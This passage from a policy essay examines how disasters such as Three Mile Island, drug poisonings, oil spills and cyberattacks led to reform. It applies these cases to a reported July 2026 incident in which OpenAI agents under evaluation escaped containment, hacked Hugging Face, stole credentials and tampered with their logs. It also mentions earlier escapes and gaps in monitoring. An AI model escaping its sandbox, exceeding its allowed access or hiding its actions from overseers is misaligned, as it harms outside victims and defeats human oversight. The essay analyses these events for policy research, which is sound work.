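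Size is measured in deaths, injuries and money. Vividness is how easily people can picture the harm or feel it in their own lives. Signal value is how strongly people take an accident as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the damage it did. A coach crash that kills thirty people is large and vivid, but people learn little about coaches from it. If a laboratory lost a vial of a dangerous virus and found it the next day, there would be no damage and nothing to film, but the signal value would be high.

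### Dread and the unknown

In one of the studies that the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987), people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether the risk was new, whether people took it voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, hazards that seemed uncontrollable usually also seemed catastrophic. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for reducing many correlated ratings to a few dimensions, and found two main ones.

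They called the first "dread". A hazard scores high on it if people feel they can't control the hazard, fear it instinctively, expect it to be fatal or catastrophic, and think that some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. The second, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, can't be observed, aren't known to the people exposed, and cause harm that appears late.

| | Better known | Less known |
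|---|---|---|
| Less dread | Bicycles, downhill skiing | Microwave ovens, caffeine |
| More dread | Handguns, coal mining accidents | Reactor accidents, radioactive waste |

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread, the dimension that best predicted how strictly people wanted government to regulate a hazard. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths per year much more closely. In an earlier comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

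Researchers had collected those rankings before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not create the fear. But in a 1956 poll cited by Walker (2004) in *Three Mile Island*, 69% of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. Other technologies could also become as frightening over time.

Slovic argued that a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign of catastrophes to come. He said a train wreck can kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand railways.

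This can be rational. Suppose an industry has run its plants for a combined 400 years. It says a serious accident should happen once in 10,000 plant-years, while critics say once in 500. If the industry is right, the chance of at least one accident by now is about 4%. If the critics are right, it is about 55%, or about 14 times as high. So if an accident has happened, someone who had been undecided should now lean heavily towards the critics, even if nobody was hurt. One more train wreck would hardly change anyone's estimate, because railways already have a long accident record.

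The ratings measure opinions about hazards, though, not what governments do after an accident. Slovic used Three Mile Island as his main example of signal value, so the accident is more an illustration of the idea than a test of it.

### Five days in Pennsylvania

The accident began early on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open. The instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water and reduced the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that about two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident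 At Three Mile Island*, the main health effect was mental stress.

Much of that stress came from not knowing whom to believe. The state's lieutenant governor told reporters that the plant's owner had given "you and us conflicting information", Time reported. On 30 March, NRC officials recommended an evacuation, partly because a report had misidentified the source of a radiation release. The official who passed on the recommendation apparently chose the distance of 10 miles downwind himself (Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*).

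Governor Richard Thornburgh instead advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left anyway. Residents rushed to withdraw money from banks, and a third of the state's 22,000 employees in Harrisburg stayed away from work, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station.

Officials then feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and did not rule this out until 3 April. That day, the federal health secretary urged the state to hand out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The state refused. The highest dose anyone could have received was estimated at the time to be 80 millirems, and federal guidelines recommended the drug only at 10,000 or more. Transcripts of the NRC's closed meetings later showed that its chairman had described himself and the governor as "like a couple of blind men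 staggering around making decisions".

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier and also gave the public pictures that the accident itself could not. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

The physical harm at Three Mile Island was small, but the accident was vivid for anyone who had packed a car and left, or watched others do so. It also had high signal value, because the people in charge were plainly surprised. It is hard to tell whether the vividness or the signal value mattered more. A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had begun in much the same way, but an operator closed a second valve in time. Although the incident was a clear warning to an engineer, neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC acted on it effectively or warned other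 plant owners, and no public alarm forced them to.

### The new rules

The mathematician John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College, led the commission, and President Jimmy Carter gave it six months to investigate. Walker, a historian who worked for the NRC, describes its report as a harsh indictment of both the agency and the companies. The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made so many mistakes. Operators were poorly trained, and a confusing control room made their errors worse. Carter's staff fully endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations.

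After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing licences for new plants while it worked out what to change. It set stricter requirements for senior operators, called for more training on simulators and required clearer instruments. From August 1980 it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. These rules were binding, so they count as reform. Birkland found that the accident changed few minds in Congress, but the NRC already had the power to write most of these rules itself.

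The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million. Plant owners had realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and they hoped to limit the NRC's role in management. The institute rates plants and embarrasses the managers of poor ones in front of their peers. In 1987 the NRC shut down a Pennsylvania plant after discovering that its operators routinely slept on duty, and the institute pressed the owner's board into replacing its top executives. The government did not require membership, but the institute lasted much longer than most voluntary promises.

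When these changes began, nobody knew how badly the reactor was damaged. A few days after the accident, the NRC estimated that any melting of fuel was "insignificant". Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982, and it took them until the late 1980s to establish that about half the core had melted. The reforms were therefore a response more to what the accident implied about other plants than to the damage at this one.

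### How far support fell

Walker reports three comparisons of public support before and after the accident.

| Question | Before | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*–CBS: approve of building more plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% |
| *New York Times*–CBS: approve of one in your community | 55% (July 1977) | 38% |
| Harris: support building more plants | 57% (October 1978) | 52% |

Some of the fall in the first poll may have come before the accident, because its earlier figure was almost two years old. Harris, which had asked only six months before the accident, found a drop of five points, although the two pollsters' questions may also have differed. In a Gallup poll that April, 65% opposed closing all the operating reactors. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

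### Was the industry already in decline?

Just Security also cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. But Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, show that US reactor orders had nearly stopped before the accident. The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report that about 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

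The two energy researchers point to several other causes. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% a year later in the decade. From 1975, utilities had at least 30% more capacity than they needed at peak times, well above their usual target of 15–20%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was disastrous for companies borrowing to build expensive plants over many years. They conclude that such factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

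This is a strong argument against the popular story that one accident killed American nuclear power, but a much weaker argument that the accident didn't cause the new rules. Koomey and Hultman accept that it led to stricter regulation, which raised costs and delayed some plants under construction. A few measures originated earlier, such as the NRC's resident inspector programme, which dates from 1977. But slower growth in electricity demand can't explain why the NRC suddenly cared so much about operator training and emergency plans.

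### What a larger disaster added

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did far more damage than the accident at Three Mile Island. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, the authorities initially evacuated some 116,000 people, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, but within five months of Chernobyl governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that have them.

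Chernobyl's damage crossed borders, which gave foreign governments a reason to act that the American accident had not. Factors other than size also mattered. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, which made the case for a duty to notify neighbours obvious, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could help draft one. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet the international response was a non-binding action plan. A larger disaster may involve more governments, but it doesn't guarantee that they will accept binding obligations.

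### Petrol queues and power cuts

Cyberattacks are closer to what rogue AI agents might do, and people usually can't see them either. In May 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company paid them a $4.4 million ransom. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping for several days. Drivers queued to panic-buy fuel, prices jumped, and the White House got involved. About three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration issued the first binding cybersecurity rules for American pipelines, which had previously had only voluntary guidelines.

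Ukraine had already suffered technically more serious attacks. In December 2015, attackers broke into three electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A year later they briefly shut down a substation near Kyiv, apparently intending to do longer-lasting damage. Security specialists studied both attacks closely, but the attacks made little lasting impression on the public outside Ukraine.

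This suggests that disruption of daily life matters more than technical severity. But a power cut in December also disrupts daily life, so the difference may lie in how long the disruption lasted. Americans were also more likely to notice an attack that left them short of petrol than one on a distant country in conflict with Russia. And American power companies already had mandatory cybersecurity standards, so the Ukrainian attacks exposed a less obvious gap in American law than the pipeline attack did.

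### What people would notice in a rogue AI outbreak

Rogue agents leave logs, which don't provide striking images. The agents would probably rate high on Slovic's "unknown" dimension because they are new and nobody can watch them at work. How much people would dread them is less certain, because that depends on whether people believe the agents could cause an unstoppable catastrophe.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did little damage, but the agents' own messages gave reporters a story about programs that worked together to cheat and hid what they had done. The story was familiar from films, as Three Mile Island was to people who had just seen *The China Syndrome*. Familiarity can help a story spread, but it also makes the danger easier to dismiss as fiction. A nuclear executive said *The China Syndrome* had "no scientific credibility".

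During the Three Mile Island accident, people in Pennsylvania spent days wondering whether to leave home while officials contradicted one another. Ordinary people faced no such decision in the July 2026 attack, which was over before the public heard of it. An outbreak still under way, with the developer, the cloud companies and the government giving different figures for the number of copies, would feel much more like Three Mile Island.

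It would also depend on what the agents did.

| What the agents do | What people would see or feel |
|---|---|
| Occupy rented servers | Nothing, unless somebody publishes a count |
| Run up computing bills | Unexpected charges, mostly for companies |
| Copy private records | A warning letter, and perhaps fraud months later |
| Contact people directly | Messages and recordings that anyone can share |
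| Stop card payments or fuel deliveries for days | Queues, empty shelves and closed shops |
| Disable a hospital's computers | Cancelled operations and diverted ambulances |

The harms in the first three rows would depend almost entirely on signal value, so somebody would have to explain why a few stolen servers mattered, while the harms in the last two rows would need no explanation. But harm that people feel directly can also draw attention away from its cause. The 2021 rules sensibly required pipeline companies to improve their security, but did nothing about the people who write ransomware. If runaway agents stopped fuel deliveries for a week, the quickest reform might likewise be a security rule for fuel companies, with no new duties for the company that lost control of its agents.

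## Does there have to be someone to blame?

After a fuel shortage or a plane crash, people want to know whose fault it was. The answer affects policy because legislators can make rules for a company, such as requiring it to test its products, but not for an earthquake. Reform seems to need a person or organization that people can plausibly hold responsible and that legislators can regulate. Its fault doesn't have to be proven, and it may not have done most of the harm.

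### Stone's four causal stories

A causal story is an account of who or what caused a harm, and so of who should pay or change. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone described how people argue over such accounts. She sorted them by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
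|---|---|---|
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: machines or people that carry out someone else's will | Accident: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
| Purposeful action | Intention: assault, oppression, conspiracies that work | Inadvertence: carelessness, neglect, unforeseen side effects |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives cigarette companies as an example of intention because they kept selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful. One of its examples of inadvertence is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which Congress meant to close gaps between pupils but also led schools to neglect art, music and history.

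If people accept that a harm was an accident, they have nobody to make demands of. They may want relief for the victims, as members of Congress do after hurricanes, but a new rule would seem pointless. Stone, quoted by Warnement (2015) in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, calls conflicts over causal stories "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". People who want new rules therefore try to show that someone could have prevented the harm, while those who would have to obey the rules often call it bad luck.

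Either side can win the argument over blame, even when both agree on the physical facts. Nobody causes an earthquake, but engineers can argue that careless building turned one into a disaster. For decades Americans mostly blamed road deaths on bad drivers. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that carmakers were selling cars they knew to be dangerous, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for cars.

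### Where a rogue agent fits

In 1989, a machine that ran amok was usually broken, so it made sense to call the result an accident. An AI agent that chooses its own methods is harder to classify, and people could tell any of the four stories about an outbreak.

| Story | What people would say happened | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A flaw that nobody could have foreseen let the agents out | Nobody, once someone fixes the flaw |
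| Mechanical cause | A criminal built agents to spread and steal, then left them to it | The criminal |
| Intention | Someone ordered the attack, or the agents chose it themselves | Whoever gave the order, or whoever builds such agents |
| Inadvertence | A developer ran a risky test carelessly | Developers |

Some people treat the agents as culprits. Nate Soares, who runs an AI risk non-profit, called the attack on Hugging Face "GPT's first felony", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). But no court can fine a model, so anyone who wants a remedy has to look for a person or company behind it.

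Experiments suggest that people look for someone to blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In another version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and participants blamed the user (87) more than the AI (47).

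The researchers then added a developer that had skipped its security tests. People judged the developer to be about as much a cause as the AI. Compared with people who had not read about a developer, they rated the user's role lower and the AI's role about the same. So people can think that an AI chose to do something and still hold its maker responsible. However, the researchers described the developer as careless and told participants exactly who did what, and those facts are in dispute after a real incident.

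### Two self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

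The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Vasquez had been looking away from the road, but the company had made it much more dangerous to do so.

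On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The taxi hit the woman and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that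 it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | One serious injury |
| Who took most of the blame | The safety driver | The company |
| Official action | Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests after eight days; the safety driver got probation | California suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days; federal penalties followed |
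| Legislative result | No new federal law; in 2021 Arizona largely wrote its permissive policy into statute | A 2024 California law lets police report driverless cars' traffic violations to the state |

Cruise suffered more as a company than Uber did, although the Uber crash did more harm. Cruise's taxi had no driver to blame, and the human driver who had caused the first collision had fled. The dispute over the video also gave officials a simple accusation they could make without understanding the software.

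In both cases, officials stopped the tests or the taxi service within weeks because they already had the power to do so. Legislators did much less. California's new law also responded to complaints from before the Cruise crash, such as driverless taxis blocking fire engines. Clear blame therefore seems to help officials enforce existing rules more than it helps legislators pass new ones, although two cases are too few to establish that.

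Blame can also shift away from the driver when similar accidents keep happening. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist noted that it was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts this response with the usual habit of blaming the driver.

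### How the attack was traced to OpenAI

Hugging Face could describe the July 2026 attack in detail before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explained that a malicious dataset had exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software. The attackers then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the AI agents involved used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

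According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the political newsletter writer Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf noticed one odd clue: the intruder was looking only at cybersecurity datasets, whereas human attackers usually want something they can sell. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still focused mostly on new attack methods and how AI had helped the defenders. Within two days of OpenAI's admission on 21 July, members of Congress were using the attack to promote a bill.

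OpenAI's own logs contained the evidence that settled the question. Saunders also summarises a Reuters report that employees found signs of an escape over the weekend of 18–19 July, more than a week after an agent first tried to break out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had not connected its agent with the hack until Hugging Face went public. Reuters couldn't establish why the employees searched the logs. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

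OpenAI knew beforehand that its models could escape. On 20 July it disclosed earlier cases, including a model that found a way out of its test environment in about an hour and posted a proposed code change on a public website. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hack. An employee told TIME that OpenAI closely monitored agents on its coding platform, but by default did not monitor models it was still evaluating. So the company apparently knew about the general danger but missed the attack itself.

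After the admission, Hugging Face, the victim, gave details sooner than OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, which Fortune covered that day, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI's full technical report came four weeks later.

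### No clear duty to report

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the attack against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Only California's law was in force in July.

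Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so they did not apply. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

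OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and probably didn't expect an attack on an outsider, so the condition about testing is arguably met. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is easier to argue now that the agents are known to have tampered with their logs. Catastrophic risk remains the hardest part to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

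Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets conditions like these until they have the information a report would provide. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have found it later and had no clear obligation to tell anyone.

### Carelessness, complexity or hype?

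Once people knew whose agents had carried out the attack, they disagreed about what had gone wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That description left open whether anyone had been careless.

The case for negligence is that OpenAI built a weak container, put dangerous agents in it and didn't watch them closely enough. Running the test without some safeguards was defensible, but it made isolation and monitoring more important. The supposedly sealed environment had an opening for installing software, and the agents found a flaw in it. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the result "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The earlier escapes make it harder to argue that this one was unforeseeable.

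Others said that the model had only done what OpenAI asked. But Saunders reports that, under the public version of the test instructions, exploiting a system through an unrelated weakness does not count. OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it used, so this isn't conclusive. OpenAI later accepted, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the agents had acted against the goals of their tasks.

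The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the idea of a "normal accident", a term the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in 1984 after studying Three Mile Island. He argued that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresees, even under good management. The July attack fits that description quite well. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in one piece of software, moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access, and then combined stolen credentials with further flaws to enter Hugging Face.

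The think tank compares it to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student wrote the worm, a program that copied itself, and it spread much faster than he intended, reaching about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, officials announced an emergency response team for computer security with four part-time staff, and specialists spent years building a wider network around it. The think tank wants similar teams for AI agents and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

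Such a team would be useful, but it isn't a binding rule. Perrow did not think accidents were acceptable just because they were inevitable. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. Although the worm's damage was unintended, a court convicted its author, Robert Morris, of a federal crime in 1990.

Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) makes the best case that OpenAI presented a failure as proof of its product's power. By describing its models as so determined and capable that they broke out, she writes, OpenAI turned an apology into an advertisement shortly before it was expected to go public. It also brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted users of its cybersecurity tools. Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack. She worries that legislators who accept the company's description will create powers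 to shut down unstoppable machines, when they should require audits, incident reports and payment for damage to outsiders.

The hype argument explains the attack itself less well, because Hugging Face had documented the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so the attack was hardly an advertisement for it. Some customers may also have concluded that OpenAI couldn't be trusted with their data.

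Negligence has the most specific evidence of the three readings, especially the poor monitoring. The others can still be partly true, since a complex system can fail in an unforeseeable way because its owner was careless, and the owner can then boast about how clever it was. Which reading is right matters for reform because a finding of carelessness points to duties that a law could impose on developers. OpenAI's voluntary changes after the attack, such as cutting off live internet access during training, show that at least some precautions were available.

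### When nobody knows whose agents they are

Attribution means establishing which system caused an incident and which company or person was behind it. This was relatively easy in July because a single developer was running its own model on its own computers, kept logs, and told the public two or three days after employees first found signs of the escape. Investigators of a self-sustaining outbreak might have none of these advantages.

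The agents would need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, where the original developer has no logs to search. If thieves had taken the weights, the developer would be a victim and a possible culprit, and might not know about the theft. If a company had published them, thousands of people could have copies. Saunders notes that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a large model, for free download days after OpenAI's admission.

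Investigators might recognise the model from its behaviour and still not know who launched it. One person might have retrained it to remove its safeguards, and another might have connected it to tools for renting servers. An agent could also have started copying itself without instructions. Each company could tell a causal story that blamed someone else. The developer could blame whoever altered the model, the cloud company could say it had only rented out a server, and both could criticise the victim's security.

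In that case, there's a good chance the blame would fall on a person near the end of the chain, such as a junior engineer who started the wrong job or a customer whose stolen account paid for the servers. A prosecution would give the public somebody to blame without changing how companies build or release agents, much as Vasquez's conviction didn't change how Uber designed its tests.

### Does unclear blame prevent reform?

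Unclear blame didn't prevent demands for reform in a study of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Richards and colleagues looked at 962 incidents, and in 9.4% of them neither the developer nor the user of the AI system was known. These cases made up 29% of the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response, such as a demand from victims or legislators. Incidents in which one known organisation had both developed and used the system made up about 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses.

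One of the unsolved cases was at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of girls circulated in 2023. The police had no copies of the images and struggled to trace them. One of the girls and her mother campaigned for new laws, and in April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create and share such fakes. Richards and colleagues think the lack of any remedy helped motivate people.

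The study is weak evidence about causes. Editors chose which responses to record, and the incidents come mostly from news reports, so neither group is a representative sample. About 80% of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, which many people already wanted to ban. A rogue agent that occupied some servers might not provoke the same anger.

Still, when blame is unclear, reform often seems to shift towards whoever the law can reach. After the Westfield case, legislators mainly wanted to punish the people who make fake images, but Congress later required platforms to remove such images, because platforms are much easier to find. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline were hard to arrest, so the new rules applied to pipeline companies. The companies that lobbied to protect open-weight models in July 2026 evidently feared something similar.

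If AI agents were copying themselves and no one knew where they came from, cloud companies would be the easiest targets for regulation, because they have offices, customer records and control of the machines. Legislators might require them to check who rents computing power and to shut down suspicious agents. That could be a good rule even if cloud companies had done nothing wrong, since they could stop copies from running no matter who made them. It would do less about agents on privately owned computers, and it would put no new duty on the developer whose model escaped.

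Reform would be much less likely if people came to see the outbreak as nobody's fault. A developer wouldn't have to prove this and might only need to keep several explanations plausible until the public lost interest. That would be easier if it had the only logs and no duty to share them.

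## Does a reform have to be drafted before the incident?

If public interest fades within months, reformers who still have to write a bill may finish it too late. Kingdon thought a policy window usually closes unless somebody has a proposal waiting. Several famous American safety laws seem to support his view, because a bill was already before Congress when the disaster struck.

But members of Congress introduce thousands of bills a year, so a researcher can find an earlier draft of almost any law, and drafts on subjects where a disaster changed nothing. A fairer test would measure how much of the final law was already in the draft, and would include at least one case in which a bill was ready before a disaster and still failed.

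### Two drug disasters

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none.

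A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. It nearly passed in 1936, but the House and Senate couldn't agree on which agency should police drug advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and it was still in a House committee when the deaths began.

The pending bill did not contain the 1938 law's best-known rule, that a company must show the government a new drug is safe before selling it. That November, the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, recommended control over new drugs in a report on the deaths. Within days, Senator Royal Copeland, the pending bill's sponsor, introduced a short bill on new drugs. Congress merged it into the pending bill, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

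In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) argue that the deaths contributed to the law, but that their effect depended on how officials and campaigners interpreted them. Officials and campaigners presented the deaths as proof that the government lacked a power it needed, rather than as the result of one firm's carelessness. Congress had also removed an old obstacle to the bill in March 1938 by giving the Federal Trade Commission the job of policing drug advertising. Some version of the bill might therefore have passed even without the deaths, but it probably would not have included the rule on new drugs.

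The second disaster revived a bill that had grown out of concern about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the subject in 1959, and in 1961 he introduced the bill, which would have weakened drug patents and required companies to prove that their products worked. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had stripped out much of it, with help from Kennedy administration officials who had not told Kefauver.

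On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in dozens of countries had taken it, and thousands of their babies had been born with severely shortened limbs. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The 1962 law required proof that a drug was effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. The problem was its safety, and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey grounds to withhold approval. Congress also tightened the rules on drug trials and patients' consent, which was more relevant to the case because the manufacturer had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, often without records of who took it. Congress left out the patent provisions, which were Kefauver's main proposal for lowering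 prices and had nothing to do with thalidomide.

These cases support Kingdon only in part. In both, Congress already had a pending bill to amend, a sponsor and years of testimony. But officials drafted the most important part of the 1938 law in the weeks after the deaths. They could do so because they had enforced the old law for decades and knew what it lacked.

### Two oil spills and the ozone hole

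From 1975, Congress tried to pass a single law on who pays for oil spills, but the House and Senate were deadlocked for fourteen years over state laws, some of which made shipowners liable without limit. The House wanted federal rules to override those laws, while the Senate wanted states to remain free to be stricter.

The Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Within two days that June, ships spilled more oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. The House gave up its demand that federal law override stricter state rules, and the final law let states keep them. Congress also went well beyond the earlier bills, which had mostly concerned liability and compensation, and added requirements such as double hulls on new tankers. Both chambers approved the final text unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August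 1990.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days and, by the government's estimate, released 4.9 million barrels of oil, nearly twenty times as much as the Exxon Valdez.

Congress also had a bill ready before the Deepwater Horizon spill. The House had been considering changes to offshore leasing since September 2009, and on 30 July 2010 it passed an expanded version with new drilling safety rules, by 209 votes to 193. Senate leaders dropped their own spill bill a few days later because they didn't have the votes. The main law that followed, the RESTORE Act of 2012, sends most of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states but does not make drilling safer. Congress never raised the $75 million limit on a driller's liability for damages, although BP's costs ran to tens of billions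 of dollars.

Congress had a bill ready both times, so that can't explain the difference, but the politics were very different. The 1989 spill damaged Alaskan waters, and most senators represented states with no tanker industry to defend. In 2010 the Gulf states that suffered the spill also depended on drilling for jobs, and their politicians protested when the Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling. Some oil-state Democrats joined Republicans in opposing unlimited liability, arguing that small drillers could not get insurance. The parties were also further apart than in 1989, and midterm elections were three months away.

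The two spills differed in other ways too. The 1990 law already made BP responsible for the clean-up, and in June 2010 the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, so the gap in the law was less obvious. The Interior Department also acted on its own authority, breaking up the agency that had overseen drilling and issuing new safety rules that October. Comparing two spills can't separate all these causes, but it does provide good evidence that a larger disaster and a finished bill aren't enough when opponents of reform can block a vote.

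The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came about partly because opponents of regulation changed their position. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. A few countries, including the United States, soon banned them in most spray cans, but industry resisted wider limits. By the time researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had already set up a forum for negotiations. The Option Space, a policy newsletter, adds that the Reagan administration, usually hostile to new rules, pushed for a strong treaty, and that the chemical company DuPont came to support regulation because it had developed profitable alternatives. Those alternatives were a technical solution as well as a reason for a powerful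 company to stop objecting.

### What was ready in July 2026

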